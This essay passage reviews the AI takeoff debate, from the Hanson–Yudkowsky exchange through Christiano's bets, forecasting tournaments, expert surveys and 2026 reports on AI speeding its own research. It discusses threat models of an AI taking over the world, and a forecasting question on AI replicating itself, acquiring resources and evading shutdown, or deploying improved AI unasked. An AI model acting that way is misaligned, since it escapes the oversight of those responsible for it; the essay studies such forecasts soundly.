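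The scheme also has a practical gap, which one of Lewis's readers pointed out. People learn what others think from their actions as well as their words. A donor who supports an AI safety group only because she defers to its founders may look to the next donor like another person who examined the case and found it convincing.

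## What happened in the recorded debates, 2008 to 2026

Hanson and Yudkowsky published their reasons at length. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, which Yudkowsky's institute compiled in 2013, fills more than 700 pages. In November 2008 Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful suddenly and without warning. He guessed that Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%.

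### The 2008 exchange

Hanson argued from economic history. He counted four jumps to a much faster rate of growth: the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. If the pattern held, another jump was likely within a century. The change would take a few years at most, and the world economy would then have a doubling time of between a week and a month. So Hanson expected a takeoff that was fast by ordinary standards, but he doubted that it would be local, because the pioneers of farming and industry had gained only a moderate lead before others copied them. He put the chance that the historical pattern would break at between a quarter and a half.

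Robin Hanson's favourite cautionary example was Douglas Engelbart, who planned in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team showed the public its first computer mouse and an early form of hypertext, but by the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson argued that this happened because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

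Yudkowsky thought past growth was a poor guide because the same kind of brain had produced all recent growth. Human engineers had kept computing power growing exponentially, and he expected progress to speed up if minds running a million times faster took over their work, though he would not say by how much. He called this argument a weak inside view, good only for rough conclusions where the evidence is lopsided.

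He did offer a toy model. Let y be the level of computing power, and suppose that human researchers raise it along the curve y = eᵗ. Now let the researchers run on the computers they design, so that their own working time passes faster as y grows. Putting y in place of t in the growth rate gives

dy/dt = e^y, and so y = −ln(C − t),

where C is a constant. This curve shoots up without limit as t approaches C. Yudkowsky expected physical limits to stop it well before that, but the shape shows what he meant by feeding improvements back into the improver.

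Hanson replied that real economies are full of such loops, in which X helps Y and Y helps X, and that they nearly always produce steady exponential growth. Anyone can get explosive growth on paper by choosing two factors and leaving out diminishing returns. He was right that the equation can't show how strong the loop would be in practice, but his historical record also contained no case in which the researchers themselves got faster.

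By December, Hanson and Yudkowsky were trying to identify the source of their disagreement. Hanson thought it was the relative importance of architecture, the basic design of a mind, and content, the many particular things it knows. Twenty insights that each doubled an AI's power would multiply it by about a million, which he thought was far too little to overtake the world. He estimated that a takeover would require more than twenty orders of magnitude of growth. Yudkowsky answered that he did not expect all of this growth in a week. He expected some years of work to reach a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of growth before the AI had advanced nanotechnology, and more after that. He also said that his argument would still hold if FOOM took two years.

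Yudkowsky thought they disagreed because Hanson treated minds as black boxes, like people but cheaper and more numerous, and never asked what would happen if someone opened one and redesigned it. Hanson said that thousands of specialists had tested the models he used, whereas Yudkowsky was using his own. Yudkowsky replied that those specialists had studied only humans. They discussed asking another economist to judge, and Hanson suggested a colleague, though this colleague already knew and liked Hanson's growth paper. Hanson had once sent him one of Yudkowsky's posts, and he offered to pass on the colleague's reply.

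In the last days of the exchange, Yudkowsky described how such arguments turn into arguments about trust. He had complained earlier that Hanson wrongly thought he could predict what Yudkowsky would say next. This complaint matters for Aumann's theorem because people who think they already know the other side's case expect to learn little from hearing it.

### What the audience votes can show

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm in New York. Yudkowsky told the audience that because they both knew Aumann's theorem, their failure to agree was "really quite embarrassing". Neither was sure of the motion's wording. On stage, Hanson recalled it as the claim that "intelligence-explosion first movers will soon dominate a larger fraction of the future world" than the first movers in farming and industry did. In his later write-up, the motion was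 that they would "quickly control" a "much larger" fraction. Both versions concern locality more than speed, so a listener could vote for either without believing that one project would take over in weeks.

Yudkowsky argued for the motion and compared intelligence to a car, a single machine that does a job. Hanson compared it to New York, which is a good city because of thousands of little things. When an audience member pressed them, they agreed that, other things equal, the less time AI takes to get from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability, the more likely it is that one group will pull ahead.

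Before the debate, 45 people voted for the motion and 40 against. Afterwards, 32 voted for it and 33 against. Hanson had "won", but *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky Jun 2011* includes a reader's objection that the margin had moved by only six votes while twenty voters had dropped out. Nobody may have changed sides, since thirteen of Yudkowsky's supporters and seven of Hanson's could have stopped voting. If the twenty had been a random sample of the original 85, at least thirteen would have come from Yudkowsky's side about one time in six. Hanson made little of his victory, remarking that contrarians usually win such debates.

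The Munk Debate of June 2023, a much larger public event in Canada, had a similar problem. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion, and 92% said they might change their minds. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, first reported a final vote of 61% to 39%. A reader then pointed out that the debate's page gave 64% to 36%. The voting system had failed at the end, and the organisers collected votes by email instead, so it isn't clear how many of the original voters answered.

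Even an accurate count would be weak evidence about takeoff. As von Wendt noted in the comments, nobody on stage had argued for FOOM. The winning side also disagreed about superintelligence, which LeCun thought possible in the foreseeable future and Mitchell did not.

### Gradual or abrupt: the 2021 talks

In late 2021 Yudkowsky argued about takeoff with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who shared many of his worries. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* calls Christiano's side gradualist, because he expected continuous progress. Yudkowsky expected something like a phase change around human-level AI.

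Scott Alexander followed the 2008 debate as a blog reader, and his *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents it as the prelude to these talks. He recalls Hanson predicting a gradual process over decades or centuries. That fits Hanson's account of how inventions build on one another, but it leaves out his forecast of an economy that doubles every month.

Christiano's "slow" takeoff would also be fast by historical standards. His 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever sustained. Christiano added that a slower takeoff implies that AI changes the world sooner, since weaker systems would already have large effects before superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky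 called this framing disingenuous because, he said, people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect the large effects to be further in the future.

Both statements can be true, because "soon" refers to the date at which AI becomes very powerful and "fast" refers to how long the transition takes once it begins. Someone can move their predicted date forward by twenty years without accepting FOOM.

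Christiano spent most of his effort trying to find a bet. He looked at how results in a field had grown with the effort put into it, and expected that trend to continue. Yudkowsky replied with a long list of apparent jumps, including the evolution of humans, nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. Several readers thought some of these had followed visible trends. But Yudkowsky didn't claim to know where the next jump would come, and until AI neared the critical level, his theory allowed trends to continue much as Christiano expected.

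Readers who answered a poll afterwards had moved towards Yudkowsky on average, perhaps only because he had supplied most of the arguments. Readers who know that a long case for one side will move them should allow for that before they read it, but one commenter doubted that most people do.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one question on which their odds differed: whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano began below 4% and rose to 8% after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano set out both predictions and added a harder test, giving a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in at least one of the contests from 2022 to 2025.

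Yudkowsky and Christiano staked their credibility, measured in bits. Yudkowsky gave the gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08), or exactly one bit, if it came. If it did not, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. When two forecasters both think an event is unlikely, its occurrence can favor the bolder one far more than its absence favors the other.

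In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Math Olympiad, enough for gold, so Yudkowsky won. It had been unclear whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of that year. Christiano later clarified this in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, but Yudkowsky would have won under either deadline. Superforecasters, generalists with a proven record on short-range questions, had given a gold medal lower odds than Christiano had. Christiano did better on his side prediction, because neither system solved the hardest problem.

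One bit is a modest amount of evidence. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would now favor Yudkowsky's judgment on such questions by two to one. The evidence also bears mainly on how soon transformative AI will arrive. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Progress toward the medal was also fairly gradual. A year earlier, a DeepMind system had finished one point short of gold, though it took up to three days on some problems.

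### Why bets settle takeoff poorly

Bets work best when two theories make different predictions early and often. The gradual and abrupt theories predict much the same news until AI is doing most of the work of improving AI. If FOOM then happens, the winner may have only weeks to benefit, and if AI kills everyone, the bet can't be paid. If humanity survives and becomes very rich, a few hundred dollars may not matter to either party. Prediction markets have the same problem, since traders have little reason to buy a contract that pays only when money is no longer useful.

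One remedy is to pay the pessimist up front, since they couldn't collect after the world ended. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. But someone with no fear of AI could accept the same deal because they needed the cash, treating it as a thirteen-year loan at about 5.5% real interest. The bet also has a deadline, so the pessimist could lose simply because AI came later.

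### Scoring the old predictions

Another way to test the debaters is to check what they predicted would happen before takeoff. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review posted on LessWrong in 2023, did this for the 2008–2013 material.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a good route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or computer emulations of brains? | AI | Emulations, slightly more likely | Yudkowsky, by a little |
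| Will AI systems share what they learn easily? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Will advances in one project help others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
| What matters most for progress? | Algorithms | Computing power and content | Hanson |
| Does AI need accumulated human knowledge? | Much less than people think | Yes | Unclear |
| Does progress come from a few large insights? | Yes | No, from many small ones | Leans to Hanson, depending on the reading |

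The review put Hanson slightly ahead. Its most important judgment was about computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a 2008 desktop could run a mind about as capable as a human's, but the systems that succeeded used vastly more. The review acknowledged that by 2023 the richest laboratories were probably limited more by algorithms and data than by chips. Its overall verdict covers AI's development up to then, and the balance could change once AI systems search for algorithms themselves.

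The answer to the question about human knowledge depends heavily on which evidence one chooses. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky counted this against Hanson. Hanson thought it was very weak evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools might improve quickly without human knowledge. Language models then became far more general by training on an enormous amount of human writing, which seems to favour Hanson. Yudkowsky later said that he had also argued in 2008 for simple designs that generalise widely, but the reviewer searched the text and could not find a clear statement of that argument.

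Readers disputed several of the verdicts. One later reviewer went further, suggesting that a prediction whose outcome people still dispute after its time has passed may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting. This criticism has some merit, but the sharing of designs and the failure of Cyc are reasonably clear cases. A bigger limitation is that every row concerns the years before takeoff. Hanson may have been right about how today's AI would develop and still be wrong about what happens when it begins to improve itself.

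In 2022, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued more broadly in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people gave too much weight to Yudkowsky's near-certainty of catastrophe. Around the turn of the century, Yudkowsky had expected dangerous nanotechnology by 2010 and had hoped his own small institute might build a superhuman AI at about the same time. Garfinkel also thought events since 2008 had supported Hanson's side of the FOOM debate.

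Defenders replied that Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the first of these forecasts and had disowned them long ago. They also objected that a list of failures leaves out his largest success, taking the danger of AI seriously years before most experts did. Garfinkel had admitted that his examples were selective. The youthful errors probably deserve little weight now, but the replies do little to defend the 2008 forecasts, which Yudkowsky made as an established writer on the subject. Garfinkel was also questioning Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger's probability, which could be wrong even though he recognized the danger early.

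### Where the disputants stood in late 2026

By late 2026 Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year. This estimate is mainly about how soon superintelligence might arrive, so it is not simply a concession to Yudkowsky, but it does cast some doubt on a slow takeoff as Christiano had earlier defined it. If such a system appeared that quickly and world output then doubled in a year, the four-year doubling that his definition requires would not have come first.

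Other forecasters disagreed more directly about speed. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, gave a 10–20% chance of a software-driven explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI without much more hardware, within about three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the scenario *AI 2027*, gave it more than 50%. This disagreement is a better test than most. If their probabilities are taken as 15% and 50%, Kokotajlo's forecast would score about 1.7 bits better than Erdil's if the explosion happened, and Erdil's would score about 0.8 bits better if it didn't. However, the question combines how soon an explosion starts with how fast it is, so Kokotajlo's forecast could score worse because the explosion started in year four.

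The economists had changed their views less. Hanson argued again in 2023 that a local takeoff needs several unlikely things at once, including a method of self-improvement far better than any before it and owners who fail to notice what their system is becoming. Tyler Cowen, who had written with Hanson about disagreement, said in 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 already counted as artificial general intelligence. Yet he expected AI to raise annual economic growth by only about half a percentage point, because people and institutions would be slow to make use of it.

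Direct evidence on whether AI was speeding up its own development had begun to appear, but it was mixed. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the gain probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

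Google DeepMind had reported no significant acceleration a month earlier, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Then in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

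The two companies used different measures, so both reports could be accurate. A doubled pace at one company is more than a sceptic about self-improvement would have expected, but far less than FOOM. Christiano's theory predicts a stage like this, and Yudkowsky's is consistent with it. To tell the two theories apart, an observer would need to know whether each gain in research speed makes the next one come sooner, and whether Anthropic's rivals can keep up.

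## What tournaments and surveys found about experts who disagree

Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano are only three people, and they may be unusually stubborn. Since 2022, researchers have studied larger groups who disagree about AI, and have paid some of them to try to change each other's minds. Most of these studies covered catastrophe or the pace of AI progress, and few covered takeoff directly. Their figures are not odds of FOOM, since a person can fear a slow takeoff or expect a fast one to go well. The participants' behavior is more relevant to the takeoff debate, namely whether arguments changed their minds, whether they could name evidence that would, and whether the more accurate forecasters favored one side.

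### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants made their own forecasts and then refined them in teams, over four stages. The institute gave prizes for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had a motive to persuade as well as to be right.

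The institute could not pay forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for distant questions it used reciprocal scoring, in which people also predict the other participants' forecasts and earn a higher score the closer they come.

The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100, and a 3% chance that it would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

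They write that this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians weighing evidence about the future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they don't risk being embarrassed soon. In support, they point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. However, anyone who expects dangerous AI in a few decades would forecast the same way even without this bias.

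They also found that the most worried participants overestimated how worried everyone else was. Aumann's theorem requires people to know each other's opinions, and some participants apparently did not, even after months of discussion.

Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts also tended to give lower estimates of risk. Hadshar cautions against giving this much weight. The superforecasters did better only at predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together. The top fifth of the AI experts was only five people.

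A survey after the tournament tested whether the two groups disagreed only because they expected powerful AI at different times. Participants assumed that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labor, and then estimated the chance of extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times as high, compared with about nine times before. When the deadline moved to 2200, the medians were 3% for superforecasters and 7% for experts. So the date at which powerful AI arrives explained only a small part of the gap, and the time allowed for things to go wrong afterwards explained rather more.

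### Eight weeks of organized disagreement

Critics of the tournament said that many participants had little exposure to the arguments for AI risk, and that discussion declined over the months. The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree in advance what evidence should change each side's mind. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results, which later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

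The study included eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The eleven concerned participants were chosen mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups argued on a private forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, where each person had to summarize the other's view.

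The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Little of that small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited something like a skeptic's argument, about how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. The skeptics' mean forecast fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

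Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding was the main cause of the disagreement, because each side could summarize the other's case well. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's overview noticed that when the skeptics listed the best arguments against them, they left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The omission is important because many skeptics reasoned that extinction needs a long chain of unlikely steps, while their opponents thought the same of survival.

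Ezra Karger, who worked on both studies, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that he saw no evidence that more time, even 1,000 hours, would have brought agreement. Scholars in other fields have had somewhat more success with adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of participants in such projects reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and most of the rest said it was complicated. But scientists can often run an experiment together, which isn't an option for people arguing about 2100.

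### Looking for a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a disputant's mind. The Center for Applied Rationality, a training organization with close ties to Yudkowsky's circle, teaches a method called double crux. Suppose Alice expects FOOM and Bob does not. Each lists narrower claims that their own view depends on, and they compare lists until they find a claim that they disagree about and that could change either one's mind. They then drop the original argument and investigate that claim.

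The institute's version scored cruxes numerically instead of requiring a change of mind. Participants estimated how likely each proposed crux was to happen, and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how much each pair of opponents should expect their disagreement to shrink once they knew whether the crux had happened. A crux therefore scored well only if it was reasonably likely to change someone's estimate of catastrophe.

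Staff and participants came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. The table gives each group's median probability for some of these questions, and the expected effect of each answer on the disagreement between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant.

| Event, by 2030 unless stated | Concerned | Skeptics | Expected effect on the gap |
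|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 5.4% narrower |
| AI can assemble a complicated model car from instructions | 20% | 5% | 2.8% narrower |
| AI, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 10% | 2% | 1.6% narrower |
| The computing needed for a leading result falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | 1.4% narrower |
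| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 0.1% narrower |
| World output grows more than 15% in one year, by 2070 | 43% | 2% | 5.3% wider |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 10.3% wider |

The best crux would close only about a twentieth of the gap, or a little over one percentage point. It also works differently from a double crux. If evaluators did find these abilities, the median skeptic's estimate would rise to 1%, still far below the concerned group's. Most of the expected narrowing comes from the case where evaluators don't find them, because several more years without such abilities would make the concerned group slightly less worried.

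The two questions closest to FOOM are about AI writing better AI and a sudden fall in the computing required. Both sides would find either event alarming. But both thought the events unlikely by 2030, and their absence by then would be little evidence about the following seventy years.

Strong cruxes are hard to find partly because no near-term question can look like one in advance to a confident skeptic. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, since the average of their possible future estimates would then exceed their present one.

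The answers were also rather unstable. In a ten-minute exercise, the median concerned participant said two AI disasters with growing death tolls would raise their estimate to 37%. When people spent about an hour on a similar question, the median was 17%, below where they had started.

The answer to the evaluators' question will be yes only if METR or a similar group concludes by December 31, 2030 that leading models have all three abilities outside a test environment. In August 2025 METR judged it unlikely that OpenAI's GPT-5 posed a catastrophic risk by replicating beyond human control, but GPT-5 is much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Even a yes might not end the argument, since one skeptic had already noted that the models might only barely have the abilities and that people might respond by strengthening their safeguards.

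### What the rest of the disagreement was about

Rosenberg and colleagues found that more of the disagreement was about the long term, which is also where their study comes closest to addressing takeoff. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

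The skeptics therefore expected an extremely slow takeoff, if any. Three of the eleven said AI would never displace humans in this way. They thought a long tail of tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide against using powerful AI widely.

The answers about economic growth support the same conclusion. Even Christiano's slow takeoff requires growth of about 19% a year for four years, so a person who gives a 2% chance to a single year above 15% by 2070 doubts his forecast almost as much as Yudkowsky's. The two groups' answers didn't overlap, with the lowest probability in the concerned group at 15% and the highest in the skeptical group at 11.2%. Knowing the outcome would not bring them together, because participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten thought it would be a sign of greater danger, eight thought it would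 suggest that people could control powerful AI, and four thought it made no difference.

The groups nearly agreed about the risk over the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable in that time. The concerned group placed most of that risk before 2100, and the skeptics after 2200.

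Besides disagreeing about dates, the two groups trusted different kinds of reasoning. Skeptics put little weight on theoretical arguments with many steps, while concerned participants doubted that past cases were much of a guide. Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed in much the same way fifteen years earlier. Participants in each group also said they would learn a great deal if people like themselves changed their minds. If the named safety researchers became much less worried, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not change theirs.

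This is the discounting problem that Yudkowsky described with Alice and Bob, measured in 22 people. The result doesn't show who was discounting correctly. One commenter on the overview argued that a complicated argument is probably bad if it fails to persuade people with good forecasting records. That would be a strong point if those records covered questions like this one, but most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from political and economic questions that resolve within two years.

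### Taking the middle

An onlooker who can't choose between the camps may decide to take the middle of 20% and 0.12%. The ordinary average is about 10%. But it is also possible to average the odds, by multiplying them and taking the square root. A chance of 20% is odds of 0.25, and 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012, so

√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.017,

which is a probability of about 1.7%. Rosenberg and colleagues used this second method, the geometric mean of the odds, when they combined two opponents' views of how likely a crux was.

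Another option is to take the median of all 22 participants' final forecasts. The most worried skeptic ended at 2% and the least worried concerned participant at 2.4%, so the median is 2.2%. That figure depends only on those two forecasts and on the institute's choice to recruit equal numbers from each side.

The ordinary average suits an onlooker who thinks one camp has the right probability and that each camp is equally likely to be the one. It barely responds to how confident the skeptics are. If they had said 0.0001%, the average would still be 10%, whereas the geometric mean would drop to 0.05%. The geometric mean treats a move from 0.1% to 1% as about as large as one from 10% to 53%, which suits an onlooker who thinks both camps have read much the same evidence with some error. But it also allows one extremely confident person to change the result a lot. Neither method is neutral, and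 the choice between them changes the answer by a factor of six.

### Who was right about the near term

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) scored forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%, close to Christiano's figure in his bet with Yudkowsky. Both groups also underestimated how well language models would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, superforecasters had given these four results a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

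The four results aren't independent, because the same unexpectedly fast progress lay behind all of them. If they were independent, they would favor the experts by about 65 to 1, but the weight of the evidence is probably much closer to that of one or two questions.

The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, though the superforecasters were less so. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Assuming that the world changes slowly helped the superforecasters on hydrogen but hurt them on AI. Individuals in both groups failed to beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend, though the participants' median forecasts were considerably more accurate than a typical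 individual's.

The institute also compared forecasters' accuracy with their views of the long-term risks and found correlations that were all close to zero. So the scores don't justify believing the superforecasters about 2100 because of their record, or dismissing them because of the Olympiad. Someone interested in takeoff might reasonably give the AI questions more weight than the price of hydrogen, but four related questions are too few to support a strong conclusion. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

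### Panels and surveys

Forecasts from 2022 and 2023 are old by the standards of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in November, and it puts new questions to 339 specialists in computer science, industry, economics and policy about once a month. In the first results, the experts on average gave about 23% to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. They gave about 28% to a slow scenario, in which AI remains a useful assistant. These are forecasts of how capable AI will be in 2030, which is related to takeoff but doesn't settle whether one project would pull ahead of the rest.

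An average of 23% could come from a panel in which everybody is unsure, or from one in which a quarter of the members are nearly certain and the rest dismiss the idea. Only the second panel would include both sides of the FOOM debate.

Surveys of AI researchers include many more people but require much less of each one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences and journals. One question close to takeoff presented the argument that a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and asked how likely this argument was to be broadly correct. Slightly more than half of those who answered thought it at least about as likely as not. Roughly a quarter chose the lowest of the five options, a chance of 20% or less. The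 question covered only speed, so Hanson could have accepted the argument without giving up his doubts about a single project taking over.

The wording of other questions made a large difference. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. For the question of when every occupation would be fully automatable, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and worked one out from whatever the question brought to mind.

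Only about 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and those who find the subject important may have been more willing to answer. The spread of answers is a bigger problem than the response rate. Some researchers think a feedback loop is very likely and others think it very unlikely, so many of them must be badly misjudging the evidence, and the survey gives no way to tell which. Few of them may hold the view at the midpoint. Thousands more respondents would make the estimate of that midpoint more precise but would not remove an error they all share.
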